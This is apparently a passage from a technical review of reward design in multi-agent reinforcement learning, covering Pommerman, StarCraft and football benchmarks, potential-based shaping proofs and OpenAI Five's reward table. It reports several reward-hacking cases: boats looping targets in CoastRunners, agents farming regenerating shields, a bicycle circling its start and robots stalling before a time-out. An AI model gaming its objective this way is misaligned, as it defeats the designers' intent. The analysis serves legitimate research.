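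In *Backplay*, Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) counted the actions their agents chose and found that the agents stopped placing bombs as ordinary training went on. The reward was −1 for anything but a win, so hiding until time ran out was as bad as dying. But their opponents did place bombs, so an agent that hid could still win by being the last one alive.

The delay makes the problem worse because the agent takes nine more actions between placing the bomb and dying, and any of them might look like the cause. Discounting also weakens the distant reward for winning far more than the nearby penalty for dying. With γ = 0.9, the value Gao and colleagues used in training, a death ten steps after the bomb keeps 35% of its weight, while a win 200 steps after it keeps less than a billionth.

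Even wins can reinforce the wrong behavior, because an agent can win when its opponents blow themselves up. The agent has to be alive to benefit, so agents that avoid bombs collect more of these wins, and training reinforces the avoidance. If the wins were equally likely whatever the agent did, they would only add noise.

*Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) describes a more elaborate case involving SimpleAgent, the rule-based opponent supplied with the game. Agents readily learn to win without placing a bomb, by standing diagonally next to SimpleAgent and trapping it on SimpleAgent's own bomb, but this doesn't work on other kinds of opponent. Team games add another false signal because both partners receive the same reward. An agent that kills one opponent and then itself still gets credit for a win if its partner kills the other opponent.

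### Training with the fatal actions removed

To test whether suicide was the real obstacle, Gao and colleagues trained agents with PPO against opponents that never moved. One set of agents could choose any action. For the other, a small program removed fatal actions before each move. It calculated how many steps the agent would need after each possible action to get out of reach of all the bombs, and ruled out the action if a bomb would go off first.

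Without pruning, the agents never succeeded in five days of training, over 5,000 rounds of 80 games. With pruning, they learned to win both as individuals and as teams. The agents trained with pruning then played SimpleAgent, which they had not trained against, in three trials of 100 games for each format. They won 70% of team games and 42% of free-for-all games against three SimpleAgents, where a player as strong as SimpleAgent would win about 25%.

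Both sets of agents also received intermediate rewards, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain the failure. They got 0.01 for each piece of wood destroyed or item collected, 0.001 for moving to a cell they had not visited recently and 0.5 for killing an opponent. These rewards were too small to make bombing worthwhile. A bomb can destroy at most one piece of wood in each direction, for a total of 0.04, while a 40% chance of losing reduces the expected reward by 0.4.

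Pruning solved only the first problem. When Gao and colleagues trained Skynet, their competition entry, with a similar filter, it won about 70% of games against motionless opponents. Against opponents that moved randomly and dodged bombs, its win rate never reached 20%, and nearly all the other games were draws. Skynet still came second among the learning agents in the 2018 Pommerman competition.

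### Sparse and dense rewards on team benchmarks

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one unit in a small battle. The standard reward is dense. The team earns a reward equal to the damage it deals to enemies, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning (*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, tested a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else in five battles from SMAX, a faster version of the benchmark. IPPO never won, and MAPPO won some games only in the three-against-three battle.

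IPPO does very well with a dense reward. On six SMAX battles, IPPO with half its reward from damage and half from winning roughly matched Osman and colleagues' own method, which uses no reward function and scored 0.956 on a normalised scale from 0 to 1. Three of the battles appear in both studies. The training set-ups differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the difference in results between the studies is very large. Osman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, training IPPO on a ten-unit battle with rewards for damage, for kills or only for the result, and on Connector with four other rewards. Results varied widely across these seven rewards, though all were reasonable choices.

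Both studies found a way to learn without a dense reward. The designer specifies a goal, here zero total enemy health, and a neural network learns which actions tend to lead to which later health totals. If a losing battle leaves the enemies at 70% health, it is still an example of how to reach 70%. With a sparse reward, the same battle would score 0 and the agents would learn nothing from it. In a battle between two mixed groups of five units, Nimonkar and colleagues' agents won 60% of games after 5 million steps. Two earlier methods designed for sparse rewards, MASER and LAGMA, won almost none.

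This still requires a designer who knows the game to decide that enemy health is what matters, which is also the idea behind the damage reward. But the exact choice seems to matter less. Osman and colleagues found that even much coarser goals, such as reducing the share of visible enemies still alive, worked reasonably well.

Agents can also exploit a dense reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how SMAC's designers rewarded damage to enemy shields, which regenerate, and the agents learned to take advantage of this. With the weights above, letting a 50-point shield refill and shooting it down again four times would earn as much as winning the battle.

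Comparing results on "sparse" StarCraft also takes some care, because papers define "sparse" differently. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes its sparse setting from MASER, whose original tests included bonuses for individual enemies and penalties for harm to allies. *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) instead bases its main reward only on the outcome of the battle.

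In Google Research Football, the sparse reward is 1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded. *Google Research Football* (2019) also defines a dense version, which adds 0.1 the first time in an episode that the team has the ball in each of a series of zones leading to the opponent's goal, up to a total of 1. Players therefore can't collect more by running back and forth. A team that scores before reaching every zone also gets the rewards for the zones it skipped, so it has no reason to delay a shot.

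Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, compared a reward for goals alone with a dense reward, using five policy-gradient algorithms. On average, the dense reward gave better and more stable results in all six short practice scenarios, such as corners and counterattacks. In full five-a-side matches, they could not easily train a winning team on goals alone, because the players learned to keep the ball and never attack. Early in training a team concedes goals but hardly ever scores, so keeping possession looks like the best way to avoid a loss. Agents that learn never to place a bomb have the same problem. With the dense reward, all five algorithms won between 95% and 99% of their matches.

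The problem was milder in eleven-a-side matches. Song and colleagues suggest that having more players makes an accidental goal more likely. Extra agents help here because only one of them has to succeed. If each of n players independently has a chance q of producing a goal, the team's chance is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1%, the team's chance is 3.9% with the four outfield players of a five-a-side team and 9.6% with the ten of a full team.

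Even with a dense reward, the best algorithm, Multi-Agent Transformer, won 99.3% of five-a-side matches but only 59.7% of eleven-a-side ones. QMIX and QPLEX, which learn the value of actions instead of adjusting a policy directly, won no full matches of either kind.

### Remedies that leave the task reward alone

A designer can also keep the task reward as it is and make success easier to find. Each way of doing this relies on knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to discover for itself:

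| Remedy | What the designer needs | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Starting near the end of the game | A simulator that can restart from any position, and a recording of decent play | The recording leads away from the best strategy, or games start from very different positions |
| A curriculum | Easier versions of the task, and a rule for moving on | The next stage is too hard, or the skills don't carry over |
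| Tree search | A simulator that is fast enough to look ahead | The search is too slow, or models the opponents badly |
| Action pruning | The exact rules that make an action fatal | The rules are only approximate and forbid good moves |
| Exploration bonuses | A description of the state in which new situations are worth seeking | Most new situations have nothing to do with winning |

Resnick and colleagues' method, Backplay, begins with a recording of one game. In Pommerman, each training game at first starts within the last 32 steps of the recording, where a win may be only a few moves away. The starting point then moves back in stages until the agent plays from the opening position. The agent never sees which actions the recorded player took, so it is free to find better ones.

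Starting an agent near the goal and gradually moving its starting point back can exponentially reduce the experience it needs. Resnick and colleagues show this in a simplified model where the goal is M steps away and a random move brings the agent closer with probability α. With ordinary training, the experience needed grows at least as fast as M × α^(−M/2). If the starting point moves back m steps at a time, the agent has to get lucky over only m steps at each stage, and the experience needed grows no faster than (M²/m) × α^(−m). With M = 20, α = 0.25 and m = 4, these bounds are about 21 million and 26,000, ignoring constant factors.

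Backplay agents trained on 100 Pommerman boards with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 otherwise. On ten new boards, they won 416 of 1,000 games against three copies of a strong search-based program. A player as good as that program would win about 20%. The agents' win rate ranged from 18% to 85% depending on the board. Agents that always started from the opening position learned almost nothing, and adding a reward of 0.1 for each item collected did not bring them level with the Backplay agents. Agents that started from random points in a recorded game also failed, although this method had been enough to solve simple mazes, so the order of the starting points mattered in the harder game.

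A curriculum can change the opponents instead of the starting position. In Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, the agents faced motionless opponents, then moving ones, then ones that placed bombs, and advanced each time they won 55% of games. The reward also changed as the agents improved. It was αe + (1 − α)R, where e rewards placing bombs and collecting items, and R depends on kills, deaths and draws. The weight α was 1 − tanh(1.2x), where x is the average number of enemies killed per game.

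At the start x is 0, so α is 1 and dying carries no penalty, which leaves the agent no reason to avoid bombs. With one kill per game, α falls to 0.17. If the agent struggles in a new stage, α rises again and encourages exploration. A comparison agent, whose α fell steadily regardless of performance, got stuck in the second stage. After further self-play on R alone, the main agent beat Skynet in 96% of games and Navocado, the top learning agent of 2018, in 88%. The result shows that the combination works, but not how much of the gain came from the curriculum.

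Navocado's developers, Peng, Pang and colleagues (2018), dealt with the same trap differently. In *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman*, they let the agent choose a destination on the board and had a path-finding program work out the route. They also began training with γ at 0.5 and raised it gradually. At 0.5, a death ten steps away has only a thousandth of its full weight, so it hardly discourages bombing. The order in which the agent learned its skills mattered here too, since an agent that had not learned to bomb wooden walls early never learned it later, even when they returned γ to its original value.

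Tree search simulates possible continuations of the game. *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019) combined it with reinforcement learning in a two-player version of Pommerman on an 8 × 8 board. One of 24 parallel training processes chose its moves by search, and the network learned to imitate those moves while also learning from the reward. Against the rule-based SimpleAgent, search alone averaged −0.23 per game and ordinary reinforcement learning −0.27. The combination did better than either. The agent also learned faster when the search simulated 75 continuations per move rather than 150, probably because the smaller number produced more examples in the same time.

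Search during play remains hard to beat in Pommerman when there is time for it. Huynh and colleagues' agent won only 30% of games against dypm, a tree-search program, and less than 9% against each of five other opponents that used search or communicated with their partners.

Exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. They change the training reward but not the task. A simple version adds β/√N to the reward for a state the agent has visited N times, so the bonus shrinks as the state becomes familiar. With several agents, it is harder to decide what counts as unfamiliar. Two robots in a room with 100 cells can each visit every cell without being on the same side of a box at the same time. Counting visits to joint positions solves this, but there are 10,000 joint positions for two robots and a million for three.

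The coordinated methods that Nimonkar and colleagues review are meant to narrow the search. CMAE gives the whole team a shared goal, chosen from rarely visited states in a simplified description of the game. MASER picks goals for individual agents from their past experience. LAIES rewards actions that affect the parts of the environment the designer has identified as important. Of these three, Nimonkar and colleagues tested only MASER with a reward for winning alone, and its agents almost never won. In MASER's earlier successes, agents were also rewarded for harming individual enemies, so they already had some indication of which experiences were worth repeating.

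## Shaping rewards that leave the equilibria unchanged

Rewarding progress as well as the result can help agents that rarely succeed, but it also lets them earn reward without finishing the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

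*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a similar failure in soccer. A robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stay next to it and touch it as often as possible.

Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1 in either direction, and the last move, into the goal, gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every forward move along the row, the direct trip earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, the agent earns the most by going back and forth forever and never reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every backward move, the loop earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as under the original rewards.

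Ng and colleagues turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. For the two robots carrying a box, Φ could be 0.1 times the number of pushes the box has moved towards the exit. Ignoring discounting, each push forward then adds 0.1 and each pull back subtracts 0.1. Pushing and pulling for 40 steps now earns nothing, whereas the earlier bonus gave the robots 2.0.

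A designer could also add Φ(s) itself to the reward at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, compares the two approaches. Adding Φ(s) directly lets an agent keep collecting reward by staying in a state where Φ is high, whereas potential-based shaping rewards the agent only when Φ increases.

### Why the equilibria stay the same

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping terms add this to an agent's return:

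[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and every later potential, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, or goes on forever with γ below 1 and potentials that stay within fixed limits, only the first potential is left:

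shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent starts in a state with a potential of 2, passes through one with a potential of 5 and ends in one with a potential of 0. The first move adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The second adds −5, or −4.5 after discounting, for a total of −2. If the middle state has a potential of −10 instead, the first move adds −11 and the second adds 10, or 9 after discounting, so the total is still −2.

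No agent's policy can affect Φ(s₀), because the game sets the starting state before anyone acts. (If the starting state is random, the average of Φ over the possible starts takes its place.) In the condition for a Nash equilibrium, shaping therefore subtracts the same number from both sides:

Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s₀) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s₀)

This holds exactly when the original condition holds. Each agent's best responses stay the same, and so does the set of equilibria.

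Ng and colleagues proved the result for a single agent, and the course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar one in 1975. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping does not change the Nash equilibria of a Markov game, however many of the agents receive it. Other researchers had already used the method with several agents without checking whether the single-agent guarantee still applied.

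In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) studied discounted games with any number of players and any mix of interests. They proved that if every player's shaping term has the form γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s), the shaped game and the original game have the same Nash equilibria. They also proved that if the terms don't have this form, there may be a transition function and a reward function for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original.

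Lu and colleagues prove the second part with a three-state game. Player 1 can go straight to the final state or take a detour through a middle one, and the other players' actions have no effect. Suppose the task reward is 0.5 for going straight and 0 for the detour, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for entering the middle state. Going straight was the better choice, but with the bonus the detour earns 1 and going straight still earns 0.5. The same construction works for any other term that is not potential-based. If the term favours one route, a task reward that favours the other by half as much gives a game in which shaping reverses the best choice.

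A bonus without the potential-based form can still be harmless in a particular game. If going straight earned 2 in this example, a bonus of 1 for the detour would leave the equilibria unchanged. But the designer would have to know the game's rewards and transitions to be sure of that, whereas potential-based shaping is safe without this knowledge. For single agents, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

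Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that, besides equilibria, shaping preserves any property that depends only on the order of expected returns or the differences between them. For instance, if two chess players have different potentials, their returns add up to the constant −Φ₁(s₀) − Φ₂(s₀) instead of zero, so one player's gain is still the other's loss.

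*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to populations so large that each agent responds only to how the others are distributed across states. The potential can then depend on that distribution as well as on the agent's own state. The paper aims to infer rewards from observed behaviour, and the guarantee makes this harder because many different reward functions lead to the same equilibria. Some papers on dividing a team's reward among its members also claim the guarantee for their methods.

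### Conditions that are easy to break

The cancellation works only if the shaping term and the learning algorithm use the same discount factor. Suppose an agent discounts with γ = 0.95 and moves from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 10, then back. If the shaping term also uses 0.95, the first move adds 9.5 and the second subtracts 10, which is worth 9.5 after discounting, so the loop adds no net reward. If the designer leaves γ out of the shaping term, the first move adds 10, while the second still subtracts 10, worth 9.5 after discounting. The agent then gains 0.5 from the loop, so it can be rewarded for going in circles, as in the bicycle example.

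In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained up to eight agents to carry items between machines in a simulated factory. In most experiments, they computed the shaping with a discount factor of 1 but trained the agents with 0.95. They acknowledged that this mismatch breaks the guarantee, but judged the practical effect negligible in their case, based on one set of runs in which they used 1 for both and moved the agents to a state with zero potential at the end.

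Those runs are weak evidence because the study used changes in potential as the whole reward, rather than adding them to a task reward. Under the correct conditions, these changes telescope to the same return for every policy. The guarantee still holds, but the game it preserves is one in which all policies are equally good. Anything the agents learned must have come from something the theorem doesn't cover, such as errors in their value estimates.

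The same arithmetic applies to penalties. Ritz and colleagues' potential falls by 0.4 with each collision. If the potential has to return to zero at the end, the agent gets back everything it lost, so the penalties don't change its total reward. A penalty that reflects what the designer wants therefore belongs in the task reward.

How an episode ends matters just as much. If it stops after H steps in a state s_H, the sum leaves behind an extra term, γᴴΦ(s_H), which depends on where the agents finished. Suppose the designer of the box task sets Φ to 0.5 per push and gives the delivered box a potential of zero, but forgets about episodes that run out of time. Ignoring discounting, the outcomes are:

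| What the robots do | Shaping during the episode | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the box | +2.0 for four pushes, −2.0 on delivery | 1 | 1 |
| Stop one push short and wait | +2.0 for four pushes | 0 | 2 |
| Stop one push short, with zero potential at time-out | +2.0 for four pushes, −2.0 at time-out | 0 | 0 |

Unless the designer fixes how the time-out is handled, the robots do best by waiting at the gap. Devlin recommends ending every episode with an extra step into a state with zero potential. When γ is below 1, the leftover potential term shrinks as episodes get longer, but at γ = 0.99 it still has 67% of its weight after the box task's 40 steps.

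Without discounting, the final states only need to share the same potential, since adding a constant to every Φ then makes no difference. Klassen's goal, for example, has a potential of 9.

The dense reward in Google Research Football nearly meets these conditions. It gives a team 0.1 for each new zone it reaches, which is the change in a potential equal to 0.1 times the number of zones reached so far. But the team keeps these rewards when the episode ends, so the guarantee doesn't apply even without discounting.

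The potential may also change during training, which matters for programs that learn it as they go. Devlin adds the time of each visit to the formula:

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is when the agent arrived in s, and t′ is when it arrived in s′. When the agent leaves a state, the program has to subtract the potential the state had when the agent arrived, even if it has since changed. Suppose γ is 1 and a state's potential rises from 5 to 8 while the agent is there. Subtracting 5 on departure cancels what the agent received for entering, while subtracting 8 would leave it with an unintended penalty of 3. Devlin's proof doesn't require a potential to settle before an agent's policy can, though some researchers had believed this was necessary. In his experiments, agents settled on equilibria even with potentials that changed at random throughout training.

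### Shaping as a starting belief

If potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are best, it may seem surprising that it helps at all. The explanation is clearest in Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return after taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves the entry for its last action a fraction α of the way towards

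r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it just received and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that store Q-values in a table. One receives potential-based shaping. The other receives no shaping, but starts with Φ(s) added to the first learner's initial Q-values for each state s. If both have the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts at every step.

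To see this, take α = 0.5, γ = 1, and two states with potentials of 5 and 10. An agent moves from the first to the second and gets no task reward:

| | Shaped learner | Learner with raised starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Old value of the action | 0 | 5 |
| Reward, including shaping | 5 | 0 |
| Best value in the next state | 0 | 10 |
| Value to move towards | 5 | 10 |
| New value of the action | 2.5 | 7.5 |

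Both values rise by 2.5 and stay 5 apart. The values of the other actions in the first state also differ by 5 between the two learners, so both learners now prefer the action they just took by the same margin. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on these margins, and under those rules the two learners behave identically.

Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several agents learning at once. Shaping one agent's reward has the same effect on the other agents as giving that agent different starting values. The shaping works like an initial belief about which states are promising, which the agent corrects from experience. The equivalence requires a fixed potential, because no choice of starting values can reproduce changes to the potential during training.

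For large problems, a neural network replaces the table, and it is hard to set the network's starting values state by state. Devlin and Kudenko see this as a reason to prefer shaping, which requires only a formula for the potential.

Shaping affects policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, somewhat differently. It changes the return from any state s by −Φ(s), whichever action the agent takes there. If the algorithm evaluates each action by the complete return that follows, all the actions in that state shift equally, so the average update stays the same and only the noise changes. Shaping has more influence when a critic's predictions replace later rewards, as they usually do in PPO, because an untrained critic's predictions don't yet distinguish promising states from poor ones.

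With enough exploration, a single Q-learner in a fixed environment will eventually find the best policy whatever its initial Q-values, so a poor potential only slows learning. With several learners, each agent's early Q-values affect which actions it tries, which changes what the others experience and learn. If the game has more than one equilibrium, the potential may therefore change which one the agents reach.

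### A game with two kinds of equilibrium

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a coordination game for two agents. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe route, which always earns 9, and a joint route. On the joint route, both agents then choose action a or b without knowing the other's choice. They earn 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't.

Matching on a and matching on b are both equilibria. Taking the safe route can be one too, although it earns less. Failing to match is never an equilibrium, because agent 1 could earn more by taking the safe route. Suppose agent 2 would choose its more likely action on the joint route with probability p. Agent 1 does best there by choosing the same action, which earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. This exceeds the safe route's 9 only if p is above 0.95. Early in training, agent 2 acts almost randomly, so the joint route is worth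 about 0 and the safe route looks far better.

The researchers trained pairs of Q-learners for 100,000 episodes, without discounting, and repeated each experiment 100 times. One set of agents received no shaping. A second received potentials meant to encourage matching: 5 at the start, 10 on the joint route, 15 after a match and 0 everywhere else. A third received the same potentials, except that the 15 followed a mismatch instead of a match.

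| | No shaping | Potential favours matching | Potential favours mismatching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents match on the joint route | 72% | 100% | 0% |
| Agents settle on mismatching | Never | Never | Never |

The agents with the bad potential settled on the safe route, the worse equilibrium, after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped agents took about 29,000 to settle. After 2,000 episodes, the agents with the good potential were already more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever became.

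Neither potential could make mismatching worthwhile, because each lowers the total reward for every outcome by 5, the potential of the starting state. With the good potential, agents that match receive 5 for entering the joint route and another 5 for matching. They then earn the task reward of 10 and lose 15 when the potential returns to zero, for a total of 5. With the bad potential, agents that mismatch also receive 5 twice, but then earn −10 and lose 15, for a total of −15.

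For comparison, Devlin and Kudenko gave a fourth set of agents ordinary bonuses for entering a state, which the agents kept. These were 5 for the start, 10 for the joint route and 30 for a mismatch:

| Outcome | Task reward | Total with either potential | Total with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint route, match | 10 | 5 | 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 |
| Joint route, mismatch | −10 | −15 | 5 + 10 + 30 − 10 = 35 |
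| Safe route | 9 | 4 | 5 + 9 = 14 |

With the bonuses, the task's worst outcome earns the most reward. Either agent can raise the total from 25 to 35 by switching its action alone, so matching is no longer an equilibrium, and the agents learned to mismatch.

The bonus for a mismatch was twice as large as the corresponding potential, so the experiment does not compare equal amounts. A bonus of 15 would have given mismatching a total of 20, still below the 25 for matching. But the safe route would no longer have been an equilibrium, because it earns 14 and the joint route would have earned at least 20 whatever the agents did there. In this game that change would have helped, since only the two best equilibria would have remained. A designer who knows the game well may reasonably prefer such a bonus, but the theorem does not cover it, so a designer who is wrong about the game could make the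 equilibria worse.

### Steering towards an equilibrium

Potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria, but it can change which one the agents reach and therefore how much reward they earn. In the coordination game, shaping with the bad potential met the theorem's conditions, yet the agents earned 9 when they could have earned 10. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agents reach any equilibrium at all. Whether they do depends on the learning algorithm.

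The equivalence with starting values may explain how the bad potential misled the agents. They behaved as if they had started with values of 10 for the joint route and 15 for a mismatch. This drew them onto the joint route and then towards mismatching, which lost them 10 each time. The joint route soon looked worse than a guaranteed 9, and they stopped taking it before they had learned to match.

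This effect is hard to predict. In his thesis, Devlin repeated the experiment with the safe reward lowered from 9 to 5 and only 500 episodes of training, during which random exploration faded quickly. The potential that favoured mismatching now led agents to match more often than the potential designed for matching did. He argues that it encouraged them to try the joint route, where they discovered the reward for matching. Even random potentials did better than no shaping. But a potential that favoured the safe route always led agents to take it.

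The unshaped agents changed too, matching less than 10% of the time, down from 72%. The lower safe reward should have made the joint route more attractive, because with a safe reward of 5, agent 1 needs agent 2 to be only 75% predictable, compared with 95% before. The shorter training and fading exploration probably outweighed this. A potential tested under one set of training conditions may therefore steer agents differently under another.

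Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already used shaping to steer agents towards cooperation. Potential-based shaping can't do this in a one-shot game, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's earlier moves, so cooperation can also be an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko report that in the 2008 experiments, an agent with shaping could lead one without it to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

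### Choosing a potential

For a single agent, the ideal potential is V*(s), the agent's expected return from state s if it plays optimally. Suppose A and B act as one agent, C is absent and γ is 0.9. With k pushes still to go, V* is 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, which is about 0.66 at the start. For a successful push from there, shaping adds 0.9 × 0.9³ − 0.9⁴ = 0 to the reward. For a wasted step, it adds 0.9 × 0.66 − 0.66, about −0.07. Every correct action now brings a total reward of zero, including the last, where the delivery reward of 1 cancels the final drop in potential. Every mistake brings an immediate negative reward, so the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead, without waiting to see whether the box gets out.

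A designer who knew V* would hardly need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested this in a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent that heads for the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, and each step costs 1, so a reasonable estimate of V* is

Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

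For example, this gives −20 at 16 squares from the goal. For a harder task, in which the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, they based the potential on how many of these five subgoals remained. Such potentials substantially reduced learning time. The guarantee holds even if the estimate is inaccurate, though a poor estimate can slow learning.

With several agents, V* also depends on what the others do, so each equilibrium can have its own V*. In the coordination game, if the agents match reliably, the joint route is worth 10 and the safe route 9. If both would choose at random on the joint route, that route is worth 0 and the safe route is still worth 9. Each set of values is correct for its own equilibrium, but using the first set as potentials rewards agent 1 for taking the joint route over the safe one, while using the second penalises that choice by 9.

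Devlin proposes deriving potentials from plans, so that agents receive shaping rewards for following a plan's steps. A central planner can give the agents compatible plans and thereby also settle which outcome they should aim for. Agents with competing interests may refuse to share the information this requires. Each can instead plan as though it were alone, but the resulting potentials may draw several agents towards the same place or task.

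## Bonuses for intermediate events: the case of Dota 2

An event bonus is a reward that the designer sets by hand for an event during a task, such as capturing a resource or destroying a building. The agent keeps the bonus and can often earn it again by repeating the event, whereas potential-based shaping subtracts earlier rewards when the agent loses progress or the episode ends. Bonuses are easy to write because the designer only has to list events that good players tend to bring about, but they are not guaranteed to preserve the best policies or the equilibria.

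The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a well-known example of what can go wrong with bonuses for intermediate events. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found a lagoon with three targets and drove in circles, hitting them each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

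DeepMind (2020) uses the boat as an example of shaping that changes the best policy. Ignoring discounting, potential-based shaping would have given the boat no net reward for its laps. The boat is an extreme case, though, because the bonuses were its whole reward. Designers more often add bonuses to a reward for winning.

### The reward function of OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes each defend a base. A team wins by destroying the other's main building, the ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for the agent. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained an agent, OpenAI Five, to play a slightly restricted version with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The agent learned by self-play with PPO over ten months. In April 2019 it became the first AI system to beat the world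 champions of an esport, defeating Team OG by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting games the human players abandoned.

OpenAI's team wrote the reward function at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. These are some of its entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
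| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero that gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero that gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that makes the kill |

The last entry subtracts 0.6 for a kill because a kill also brings gold and experience, which have rewards of their own, and the designers thought that these rewards together were too large. The total can still be positive. If a kill brings 300 gold and 400 experience, for instance, the hero receives 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 2.0.

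Berner and colleagues modelled the reward function loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that its guarantee does not apply. The entry for changes in a hero's health behaves much like a potential. A hero loses 0.56 in reward when it falls from full health to half, and regains the 0.56 when it heals. Gold works differently, because a hero that loses its gold keeps the reward for having gained it.

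OpenAI also subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. If one team's heroes average 2 and the other's 1.5, the averages become 0.5 and −0.5. Equal gains cancel out, so in self-play the two teams can't both earn high rewards by leaving each other alone and collecting gold.

A further adjustment depends on the time. Heroes become much stronger over a game, so the late stages produce more rewarded events, and training would otherwise concentrate on them. The team therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

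0.6^(T/10),

where T is the number of minutes played. Destroying a barracks is then worth 2.2 after 20 minutes, 1.3 after 30 and 0.6 after 45. The table seems to value a barracks above a win, but this is no longer true after the first four minutes.

Discounting has the opposite effect, because it makes a distant win count for less. Berner and colleagues describe the discount factor by its horizon, the length of a step divided by 1 − γ. They raised the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during training. With a horizon of 180 seconds (γ ≈ 0.9993), a win 20 minutes into the game is worth about 0.006 at the start, the same as one unit of gold. With 840 seconds it is worth 1.2, or 200 units of gold. Early in training, therefore, the agent's opening play depended almost entirely on the bonuses. When the researchers continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons, up to 6 to 12 minutes, its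 win rate rose.

### Team spirit

A hero that receives only its own rewards has no reason to help a teammate at its own expense. If all five heroes share every reward, credit assignment becomes harder. Berner and colleagues chose a point between these extremes with a number τ, which they call team spirit:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned itself, ρ̄ is the team's average and rᵢ is what the hero receives. Suppose one hero holds off the enemy and dies, earning −1. This lets a teammate earn 3, while the other three heroes earn nothing. The average is 0.4, and the heroes receive:

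| Team spirit τ | Hero that earned 3 | Hero that died | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.22 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
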